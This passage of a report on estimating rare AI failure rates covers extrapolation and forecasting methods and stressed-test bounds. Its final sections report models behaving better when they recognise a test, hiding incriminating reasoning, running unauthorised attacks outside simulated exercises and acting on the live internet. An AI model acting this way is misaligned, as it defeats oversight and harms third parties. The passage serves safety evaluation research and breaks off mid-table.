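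This saving applies to sorting requests, not to estimating each failure rate accurately. The score was the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen request from the failing group above one from the other group. If every extrapolated rate were ten times too low, the ranking and the score would be the same. The grouping is also imprecise, since a request that fails about once in 100,000 rollouts can easily land in either group. Sorting still helps a developer decide which of many requests need closer study, but it does not justify claiming that a particular request fails once in a million rollouts.

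Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this experiment. However, the importance sampling drew its answers directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues adjust their proposal distribution to keep it close to the model under test. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how extrapolation compares with their full method.

### Measuring the rate and the slope from one batch

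Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, credit Logit Path Extrapolation to Pernice and Aranguri and develop it further. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret tokens (password-like strings) in a time that doesn't depend on their contents. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time that test takes can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 direct rollouts, the model typically doesn't fail at all.

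ALE pairs the model under test with the version from before the extra training. It uses the formula above with α shifted down by one, so the tested model is at α = −1 and the earlier version is at α = 0. Failures may be rare in the earlier version too, so the "amplify" step raises α above 0, where they become common.

The next step is to decide where to measure. Logit Path Extrapolation spends labelled rollouts on this search, meaning rollouts that a judge has classified as failures or not. ALE uses unlabelled ones. From the token probabilities, it calculates how much the answers at each setting differ from those at setting 0. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. ALE then treats the change as if it consisted only of a shift from good answers to failing ones. If the failure rate is q at setting 0 and P at setting α, this gives

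D ≈ P ln(P/q) + (1 − P) ln[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

Once nearly every answer fails, D levels off at −ln q. A plateau at 6.9 would correspond to a q of 1 in 1,000. This q is not the true failure rate, because the failing answers also change among themselves. But the calculation only has to show roughly where the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line. ALE measures at α*, the upper end of the last straight stretch before saturation. In the example, α* is 4.5, which matches the stretch the researchers picked by eye from labelled results.

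The tester then draws 1,024 rollouts at α* and labels them. In the example 124 fail, so the measured rate P* is about 12%. The same failures also supply the slope of the line. For each failing answer y, the tester adds up over its tokens

G(y) = Σ [d(y_t) − average d at step t]

where d is a token's log-probability in the earlier version minus its log-probability in the tested model, and the average is over all the tokens the blend might have chosen at that step. G is the rate at which the log-probability of that exact answer changes as the dial turns. The slope of the log failure rate, s, is the average of G over the failing answers.

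This is because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Suppose there are only two, with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 and G values of 1.5 and 2.5. The first probability grows by 0.135 per unit of the dial and the second by 0.075, so their total of 0.12 grows by 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by 0.12 gives a slope of 1.75. The average of the two G values, with weights of three-quarters and one-quarter, is also 1.75, and a random sample of failures contains the two answers in about those proportions.

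A tester can estimate the slope from failing answers at one dial setting by calculating their probabilities at neighbouring settings. Hardware engineers have no equivalent way to estimate activation energy from failures at one temperature.

The last step is to follow the line to the target:

P(β) = P* exp[(β − α*)s]

The β in this formula is a dial setting, not the Weibull shape. It is −1 for the model under test and 0 for the earlier version, so one batch gives an estimate for both. With the same number of labels, Reichherzer and colleagues found that this method was typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four dial settings, as in Logit Path Extrapolation.

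### How close the estimates came

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each the failure rate of one model on one coding task. Twenty-nine targets involved a single short expression, like the secret comparison, and the other 12 involved whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code is secure as well as correct. The extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. With 1,024 direct rollouts per target, testers would often have seen no failure. Two of the four misses involved whole functions, with extrapolated rates 0.12 and 5.03 times the direct count.

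ALE saves labels more than it saves computing. For the short expressions, it used about 50,200 rollouts and labelled about 14,300 of them, with the rest coming from an unlabelled scan. The competing method, importance sampling with a proposal chosen from the same dial, used 56,100 rollouts, all labelled. It was also slightly more accurate on these tasks, with a typical error of 1.19 against 1.36 for ALE. A tester would therefore gain little from ALE there if an automatic judge could label answers at almost no cost, but much more if experts had to read each answer.

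The count of 37 out of 41 also makes ALE look a little better than it is. It leaves out a task for which 698 of the 1,024 rollouts failed at the chosen setting, because ALE gives no estimate when more than half fail. Without this rule, ALE would have overestimated the task's two rates by factors of 11 and 71. The researchers added the rule after making a direct count for that pair of models. The comparison also leaves out targets with fewer than five failures in the direct count, since nobody can check an estimate well against so few.

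### What an error in the slope does

In the secret-comparison example, the measuring point is 5.5 units of the dial away from the model under test. Suppose the true failure rate of the model under test is 1 in 100,000. The rate then falls by a factor of 12,000 from the 12% at the measuring point, which requires a slope of 1.71 per unit. A 10% error in the estimated slope changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of exp(0.1 × 1.71 × 5.5), or about 2.6. The tester would report 2.6 in 100,000 if the slope estimate were too low, or 0.4 in 100,000 if it were too high.

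More generally, a relative error ε in the slope multiplies or divides the answer by the acceleration factor raised to the power ε. The same rule holds in hardware, where the slope of the Arrhenius line is the activation energy. The 19-unit plan for an electronic component had an acceleration factor of 78, so a 10% error in the activation energy changes that factor about 1.5-fold. The AI extrapolation is more sensitive because it covers a much larger range. For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a 10% error in the slope would change the answer fourfold.

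With 124 failures, the standard error of the slope is at most 10% if the standard deviation of the individual G values is at most about 1.9. The measured rate of 12% is uncertain by only about 8%, so most of the sampling error in a long extrapolation comes from the slope.

The error can be larger if the line bends. If the slope changes by 0.05 with each unit of the dial, the extrapolation over 5.5 units is wrong by a factor of about 2.1, and at 0.1 per unit the factor is 4.5. ALE can estimate the bend at the measuring point, but not between there and the model under test.

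### Why the line bends

The bend at any setting is the difference between two quantities:

bend = (variance of G among failing answers) − (average of V among failing answers)

V is the variance of d at each step of an answer, summed over the answer's tokens. When the second quantity is larger than the first, the curve flattens as the dial rises, and a line drawn from the measuring point overestimates the tested model's failure rate. When the first is larger, the curve steepens and the line underestimates the failure rate. Where the curve looks straight, the two quantities roughly cancel.

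The log rate necessarily flattens as the failure rate approaches 100%. Suppose that in the example with a 12% rate at α = 4.5, the log odds followed an exactly straight line instead of the log rate. Extending a line through the log rate at that point would then give the tested model a rate of 2.8 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If the tester measured where half of the answers fail, the estimate would be about 160 times too high. In one experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues measured one unit above the point the scan had recommended, and only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. When they measured two units below it, 29 of 35 were, and four targets got no estimate.

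The steepening comes from a mixture of failures, because those that respond most strongly to the dial dominate at high settings, even though they may be a small part of the total in the model under test. An example comes from the discussion of Logit Path Extrapolation. Suppose the model under test calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe variant says "numbskull" often but almost never "buffoon". As the dial is turned up, "numbskull" becomes common and "buffoon" doesn't. A tester who counts insults at high settings sees almost only "numbskull" and extrapolates its line back to 1 in a million. The true rate of insults is 11 in a million, so the estimate is 11 times too low.

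This is the AI equivalent of a failure mechanism that heat barely speeds up. More rollouts at the same high settings would not correct the estimate.

The second insult can even become rarer as the stress rises. On a single step, a token gains probability only while its d is above the average, and the average climbs towards the highest d as the dial turns. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified model, in which most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, and only a few keep rising. They observed the same pattern in experiments on eleven language models, but the share of answers that showed the target trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases, strong steering made the model produce mainly punctuation, and the trait became less frequent again. These experiments used activation steering,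 which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, so they are only indirect evidence about blends of two models.

### When errors cancel

The function tasks from CWEval show what happens when failures take several forms. Here both models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from the same training run, and the later one failed less often. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the failures at high dial settings. The table gives five of the 12 targets:

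| Target | Direct failure rate | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Reweighted ÷ direct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later checkpoint | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| File conversion, step 8 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File conversion, step 9 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Text-pattern check, later checkpoint | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

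The reweighted figures come from applying importance sampling to the same batch of failures used for the extrapolation. Reweighting is usually the more accurate of the two where coverage is high, but it can fail badly where coverage is zero. For the later encryption checkpoint, the reweighted estimate was only 0.013 times the direct count, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.02. The interval did not reflect the error, as is usual when a proposal misses a kind of failure.

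Extrapolation looks much better for this target, at 1.31 times the direct count, but two errors probably cancelled. Reweighting fairly estimates the rate of those failures that the batch contains, and the extrapolated figure is 100 times higher than that estimate. The line therefore seems to have greatly overestimated the kinds of failure it was based on, while leaving out the kinds that made up the real rate. The earlier checkpoint, which lies on the same line, supports this, because the line falls 125-fold between the two checkpoints while the direct counts fall only about 33-fold. For this task, the unlabelled scan had found no straight stretch, and ALE had used a fallback rule to choose the measuring point.

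The file-conversion task adds a reason for caution. For the checkpoint at step 8, the extrapolated rate is within 14% of the directly counted rate, which is based on only five failures. At step 9, after slightly more training, the extrapolated rate is eight times too low. The directly counted failures at both steps came from code that loads files safely but doesn't handle one type of error. The benchmark counts this as a security failure, although it isn't the dangerous behaviour the task was meant to test. Testers could notice such a difference by reading the tested model's failing answers, but those are too rare to collect.

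Testers could use coverage as a warning, but Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate it only because they had already run up to 200,000 direct rollouts per target. Testers can always compare the extrapolated and reweighted estimates from the same batch. A large gap means that the line bends, the sample is too small, or both. The hundredfold gap for the later encryption checkpoint would have been a clear warning. Agreement is less informative because neither estimate includes kinds of failure that never appear at high settings.

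### Evidence for the straight line

In Escobar and Meeker's terms, the straight line is an empirical model, so its support has to come from experience with the same kind of model and failure. That experience is still narrow:

| Source | Models | Behaviour | What the comparison tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Qwen 3 4B | Complying with HarmBench requests | Ranking of requests around 1 failure in 100,000 |
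| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Insecure code in short expressions and a few CWEval functions | Individual rates from about 3% down to a few in 100,000 |

Both rows are for models in the Qwen 3 family, and every rollout in the second was a short piece of code written in response to a fixed prompt. Long conversations and agents that carry out tasks in many steps are untested. The two models have another chance to differ at each additional token, and Reichherzer and colleagues note that longer answers can also distort the scan used to choose the measuring point.

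A similar regularity appears when researchers steer a model's activations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model the log-odds of a behaviour as a linear function of steering strength. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B whether they agreed with statements typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

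This makes a straight line more plausible for other model families, but it is a much easier test. Failures can't take several forms when the answer is one word. Most of the steering strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths included in it, so Bigelow and colleagues were mainly interpolating rather than extrapolating. And a high correlation between probabilities is almost no help in checking whether a prediction of 1 in 100,000 should have been 1 in 10,000, because both are close to zero on that scale.

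Before relying on the line for a new model, a developer could test it on failures that occur about once in 1,000 or 10,000 rollouts, which are still common enough to check by direct sampling. If the line predicts those well, the developer has some reason to trust it for rarer failures of the same form. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million would still be an extrapolation, and "buffoon" failures can make up most of the rate in that range.

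## Extrapolating from a small evaluation to deployment volume

The methods in the last section estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. A deployed model receives a huge number of different prompts, and the worst of them may be far more likely to cause a failure than any in a test of a few hundred. Testers can try to use the prompts they have tested to predict how likely the worst one in deployment is to cause a failure. This is also extrapolation, but from a small number of prompts to a large one. It involves no stress, because the test prompts come from the same mix as those in deployment.

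Hardware engineers do something similar when they run units at use conditions for part of the required life, fit a Weibull curve to the failures and extend it to later ages. Neither extrapolation needs an acceleration factor, but both assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data and that no new kind of failure appears there. New kinds of failure could appear in hardware as units age, but a fixed model doesn't age, so they would come from rarer prompts. A closer hardware parallel is predicting the earliest failure among 100,000 bearings from the lifetimes of 100.

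### Scoring queries that haven't failed

A query can be risky even if the model answers it safely in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This resembles the diode test described earlier, in which engineers measured each diode's loss of light instead of waiting for it to fail.

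If the behaviour is one specific answer, testers can calculate p exactly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, they have to estimate it by sampling many answers to each query and counting how often the behaviour appears.

The next step converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score uses natural logarithms, so a probability of 1 in a million gives −2.63, 1 in 100 gives −1.53, and 50% gives 0.37. The forecast concerns the survival function S(ψ), which is the share of queries that score above ψ. In a life test, the same function gives the share of units that outlast a given age.

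According to extreme value theory, the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. The theory doesn't guarantee this pattern for language models, and their argument for it is an analogy with how models improve during training. In Escobar and Meeker's terms, the line is an empirical model.

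To fit the line, testers use only the ten highest scores. In an evaluation of 1,000 queries, these run from roughly the one-in-100 score to the one-in-1,000 score. They then extend the line to Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition, S is 1/n at that score, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q(n) gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this result with log n − b. The minus sign appears to be a slip, because it doesn't follow from their previous line. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the result with a plus sign.

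Suppose the fitted line gives the one-in-100 query a probability of 1 in a million and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.5. Converting Q(n) back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)) gives 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query. As powers of ten, the four probabilities have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8, so each tenfold increase in volume shrinks the exponent by a third. With the minus sign, the formula would give the one-in-1,000 query a probability of 99% instead of 1 in 10,000.

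### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested forecasts of misuse, in which people try to get harmful technical information from a model. They chose 19 pieces of this information and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

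The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts were off by 2.4 powers of ten on average, compared with 1.7 for the line.

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For the average error to be as high as 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86%, but only for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

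Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten but barely improved the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues suspect that the ten highest scores in a larger sample are more likely to lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight.

They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

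Another set of tests covered misaligned actions. The model answered multiple-choice questions by choosing between two actions, on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The "queries" were different system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application.

| Behaviour | Forecast quantity | Error of the line | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
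| Harmful information | Highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information | Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information | Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice | Highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice | Share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

All errors are averages, measured in powers of ten. The error of 0.06 is low partly because it includes easy cases. The error was 0.19 on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation had raised the probability above 50%, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast.

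Most of the misuse forecasts concern one exact answer or a keyword within it, although a model can give away the same information in many wordings. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained the keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. When the highest probability was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the larger set, 75% of the forecasts were also above 50%. This method requires many samples, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries is a million answers.

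### Why forecasts tend to be too high

In the main misuse test, the line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would fall below the worst of n queries about 63% of the time, because each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding it. The line's forecasts therefore tend to be too high, which is safer than being too low.

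Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method places the ten points. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,000 score, but the highest score is on average about 1.8 times as rare as that on a logarithmic scale. The discrepancy is smaller for the lower scores, so the fitted line is too steep. Predicting rarity from score and then inverting the result makes the line steeper still.

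This bias remains even if the true tail is perfectly straight. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast equals the expected worst score in a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one. In the example above, the one-in-460,000 query has a probability of 4.4%, compared with 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that completely remove the bias when the tail is straight.

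A curved tail is another source of error. The forecast is too high if the scores have a ceiling that only the larger sample reaches, because the line continues past it, and too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They calculated five scores, including the length and toxicity of the replies, and used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest value of each among 50,000. The average forecast was too high for four of the five scores, but the direction of the error could change with the size of the evaluation. For a score that measures how likely a reply is to begin with an offensive word, forecasts were too low on average from 1,000 prompts and too high from 5,000 or 25,000. For a score for how improbable a whole reply is under a small language model,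 they were too high from 1,000 and too low from 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that a forecast will be too high rather than too low.

### Queries missing from the evaluation

The most dangerous underestimates occur when the evaluation misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of this kind and the model fails on it half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. In the example above, the forecast for the worst query would be 1.7%, but the true figure would be 50%. The ten highest scores could still lie on a perfectly straight line, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

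A small evaluation can miss some kinds of failure because of its sample size, just as a stressed test can miss them when heat or a less safe model brings out one kind of failure and not another. If 1,000 queries include none of some unfamiliar kind, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that such queries make up less than about 0.3% of use. That still allows up to about 300 of them among 100,000.

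The method therefore relies on an evaluation large enough to show the part of the tail that matters, and on test queries that come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

Jones and colleagues describe the deployments they tested as at most three powers of ten larger than the evaluations. They argue that a deployment of billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. The line on the graph does extend only slightly further, but each tenfold increase in volume also brings in kinds of query that are ten times rarer, and the evaluation may have contained none of them. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice the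 largest range they tested.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line describes its tail better. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small set, forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecastability loss:

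Σ w_j × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

The ranks j lie beyond the range of the small set, and the weights w_j give each power of ten in deployment size equal importance. Drawing a new split at every step matters because, with a fixed split, the model only learned to score higher on the particular tasks in the small set.

A model could also reduce this loss by failing more often, since forecasts tend to start too high. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum block any part of an update that would raise the risk on a task. They also add a term that preserves the model's ordinary performance.

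The first test of the method used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that was given a secret one-token password and told not to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. A few contained text optimised to make the model reveal it. These were so rare that the small evaluation set almost never included one, while the large deployment set almost always did.

On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold, making the error about eight times smaller. Training the model directly to leak less, recalibrating the forecast, or doing both reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training cut the probability of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 powers of ten. With leaks that unlikely, the exact forecast would hardly affect a decision to release the model, so the test mainly shows that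 training can make a tail easier to predict.

The other test used a small neural network that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids were full of traps, so the small set usually contained none and the large set about three. The squared forecast error fell 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training to perform well. After recalibration, it fell 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

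The evidence from real prompts is weaker. When Schwarzer and Niekum first trained models on WildChat's toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so the researchers don't count these results as evidence. A gentler version of the training, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the squared error about threefold on Qwen3-0.6B, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The only risk tested was that the first token of a reply would be an offensive word, which is much easier to measure than the harm in a whole answer.

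In the password and grid tests, the training data contained the same rare kind of task as the later evaluation. To use the method this way, a developer must already have found enough examples of the rare failures to train on. The tests don't show whether the training also improves forecasts when deployment brings a kind of failure the developer has never seen.

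## What a stressed test shows when the acceleration factor is unknown

Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on test queries drawn from the same mix as those in deployment. Safety testers often choose hard, hostile or hazardous tasks instead, without knowing the acceleration factor (AF), the ratio of the failure rate on those tasks to the rate in ordinary use. How much they can conclude from a test without failures depends on what they can assume about the AF.

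### Bounds from a test without failures

If a system completes n stressed trials without failing, the rule of three puts its failure probability under stress below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Dividing by the AF converts this to a failure probability in use, p. Testers who don't know the AF have to divide by the lowest value they can defend:

p < 3/(n × AF_min)

Suppose the testers know only that stress doesn't make failures less likely, so the minimum acceleration factor (AF_min) is 1. Then 3,000 stressed trials without a failure show that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 uses. The testers would learn the same from 3,000 ordinary trials without a failure.

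If testers believe the acceleration factor is between 1 and 1,000, the bound could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But a claim that has to hold for any factor in that range must assume a factor of 1, so the bound stays at 1 in 1,000 even though the true factor might be much higher.

Even a small doubt about the AF can greatly increase the number of trials needed. Suppose testers want to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. They are 90% sure that the AF is 100, but think there is a 10% chance that it is only 1. A system with that failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 stressed trials without failure if the AF is 100, and a 97% chance if it is 1. The weighted average is 14%, so the test gives about 86% confidence instead of 95%. Running 10,000 trials raises confidence only to 91%, and reaching 95% takes about 69,000. After the first few thousand trials, nearly all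 the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the AF is 1.

### When only part of use is hazardous

Testers can sometimes derive an AF from how the system is used. Let s be the share of use that is hazardous, h the failure probability on hazardous tasks and o the failure probability on all others. Then

p = s × h + (1 − s) × o

If failures can happen only on hazardous tasks, o is zero, and n hazardous trials without a failure give a bound of 3s/n. With s at 0.001 and 3,000 trials, the bound is 1 in a million. The AF is 1/s, or 1,000, and can be calculated without a physical law.

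The calculation requires hazardous test tasks that resemble the hazardous tasks in use, and a good estimate of s. If a developer finds ten hazardous tasks in a random sample of 10,000, the 95% upper limit on s is 0.0017 and the bound rises to 1.7 in a million. (Two separate 95% limits now have to hold, so the combined confidence is guaranteed to be only 90%.)

A much larger problem is the assumption that o is zero. Suppose the developer has no reason to assume it and has only 3,000 clean trials on ordinary tasks. That part of use could then fail almost once in 1,000 tasks. With n_h clean trials on hazardous tasks and n_o on ordinary ones, the 95% bound on the total is the larger of

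3s/n_h and 3(1 − s)/n_o

Here the bound is 1 in a million for the hazardous part and 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary part, so the bound on the total is about 1 in 1,000. To lower the ordinary part's bound to 1 in a million, the developer would need about three million ordinary trials without a failure.

For a fixed number of trials, the larger of the formula's two terms is smallest when the test has the same mix of tasks as use. If a developer runs 6,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000 when the trials are split equally between hazardous and ordinary tasks. It is 1 in 2,000 when they have the same mix as use, with about six hazardous tasks. Concentrating on hazardous tasks therefore weakens the claim if nothing fails and the developer can assume nothing about ordinary tasks.

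The way a system is built can give a good reason to set o to zero. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend measuring the probability of failure on demand for systems such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, which has to act only when something else goes wrong. Multiplying that probability by the frequency of demands gives the rate of failed shutdowns, and the hours between demands contribute nothing.

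An AI agent can have a similar structure. If it can delete customer records only through one tool, and access controls make that tool available in only one task in 1,000, the other 999 tasks can't end in a wrongful deletion, however badly the model behaves. This argument is only as strong as the access controls. It is much weaker when "hazardous" only means that a request looks dangerous to the testers, because a model can also do harm when a request looks innocent.

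### Earlier conclusions about software

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could relate a program's reliability in one environment to its reliability in another. They concluded that nobody knew how to do this, or even how to describe the "stress" of a software environment. Mechanical engineers can build a part to withstand loads far above normal and expect it to do well under normal ones. But software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that survives a heavy load may still fail under a light one. They therefore saw stress testing as a way to debug software, not to measure its reliability, which they said required test cases that statistically represent operational use.

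They also showed how little failure-free running proves by itself. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program runs for a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 99,000 is 1%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli discuss a different kind of accelerated testing, in which testers feed a program inputs faster than they arrive in use. They consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If a flight-control program receives ten inputs a second and testers run it at that speed, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected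 time is 16 days. This kind of acceleration therefore helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is also true of many answers from language models.

### When a model recognises the test

All the bounds above assume that the AF is at least 1. It can be lower if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Let A be the factor by which the harder tasks would raise the failure probability if the model treated them as real, and b the share of those failures that it avoids because it recognises the test. Then

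AF = A × (1 − b)

If the tasks are ten times as likely to cause a failure but recognition prevents 95% of those failures, the acceleration factor is 0.5. A clean run of 3,000 trials then supports a bound of only 1 in 500, which is weaker than the bound from 3,000 ordinary trials in which the model noticed nothing unusual.

The share b can be much larger than the share of tests that the model recognises. If the most dangerous tasks are also the most obviously artificial, a model that recognises only half the tests could avoid nearly all the failures.

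Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such measurements for Astra, which the company released in September 2026. In tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

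Awareness was less common when the tasks came from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn. Astra voiced awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the original conversations, which came from several models. When another model tried to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

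These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI reports that Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Agents can also learn a lot from their surroundings. In early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, placed an agent in an isolated test environment and found that, despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

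The effect of awareness on behaviour is harder to measure. In the coding simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra received 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but the comparison can't show how either model would have behaved if it had believed every task was real. OpenAI also uses a monitor to look for cases in which reasoning about oversight seems to have led to good behaviour, but acknowledges that the monitor's judgement doesn't establish causation. A causal test would give a model the same tasks with and without signs of an evaluation.

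Awareness can also raise the failure rate. A model may do something in what it believes is a simulation because it expects no harm. The AF would then be high and the test would exaggerate the risk, provided that the model can tell simulations from reality, which is doubtful. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

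### What the GPT-6 Astra results support

AISI's best-known result for Astra comes from a stressed test whose acceleration factor is unknown. The test simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models wrote all the tool responses, so Astra could not reach a real system. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

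Astra carried out such attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol under these conditions. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation.

The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the task. OpenAI's system card reports AISI runs in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 cases (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was in scope. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, a 30-fold drop in the rate. The 12% differs from the 29.2%, perhaps because of different test versions or ways of counting.

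To turn 29.2% into a deployment rate, someone would need to know how often real tasks resemble this scenario and how often the safeguards fail to stop an attack. If one task in 1,000 resembled it and safeguards stopped half the attacks, the rate would be about 1 in 7,000 tasks. If one task in a million resembled it and safeguards stopped 99% of the attacks, the rate would be about 1 in 340 million. Both rates assume that Astra behaves the same way outside a simulation.

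Some evidence suggests that such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. AISI ran another cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. These agents were still working on a test challenge, so ten in 122 is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use either.

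The comparison between Astra and Sol doesn't carry over to other tests:

| Test and behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
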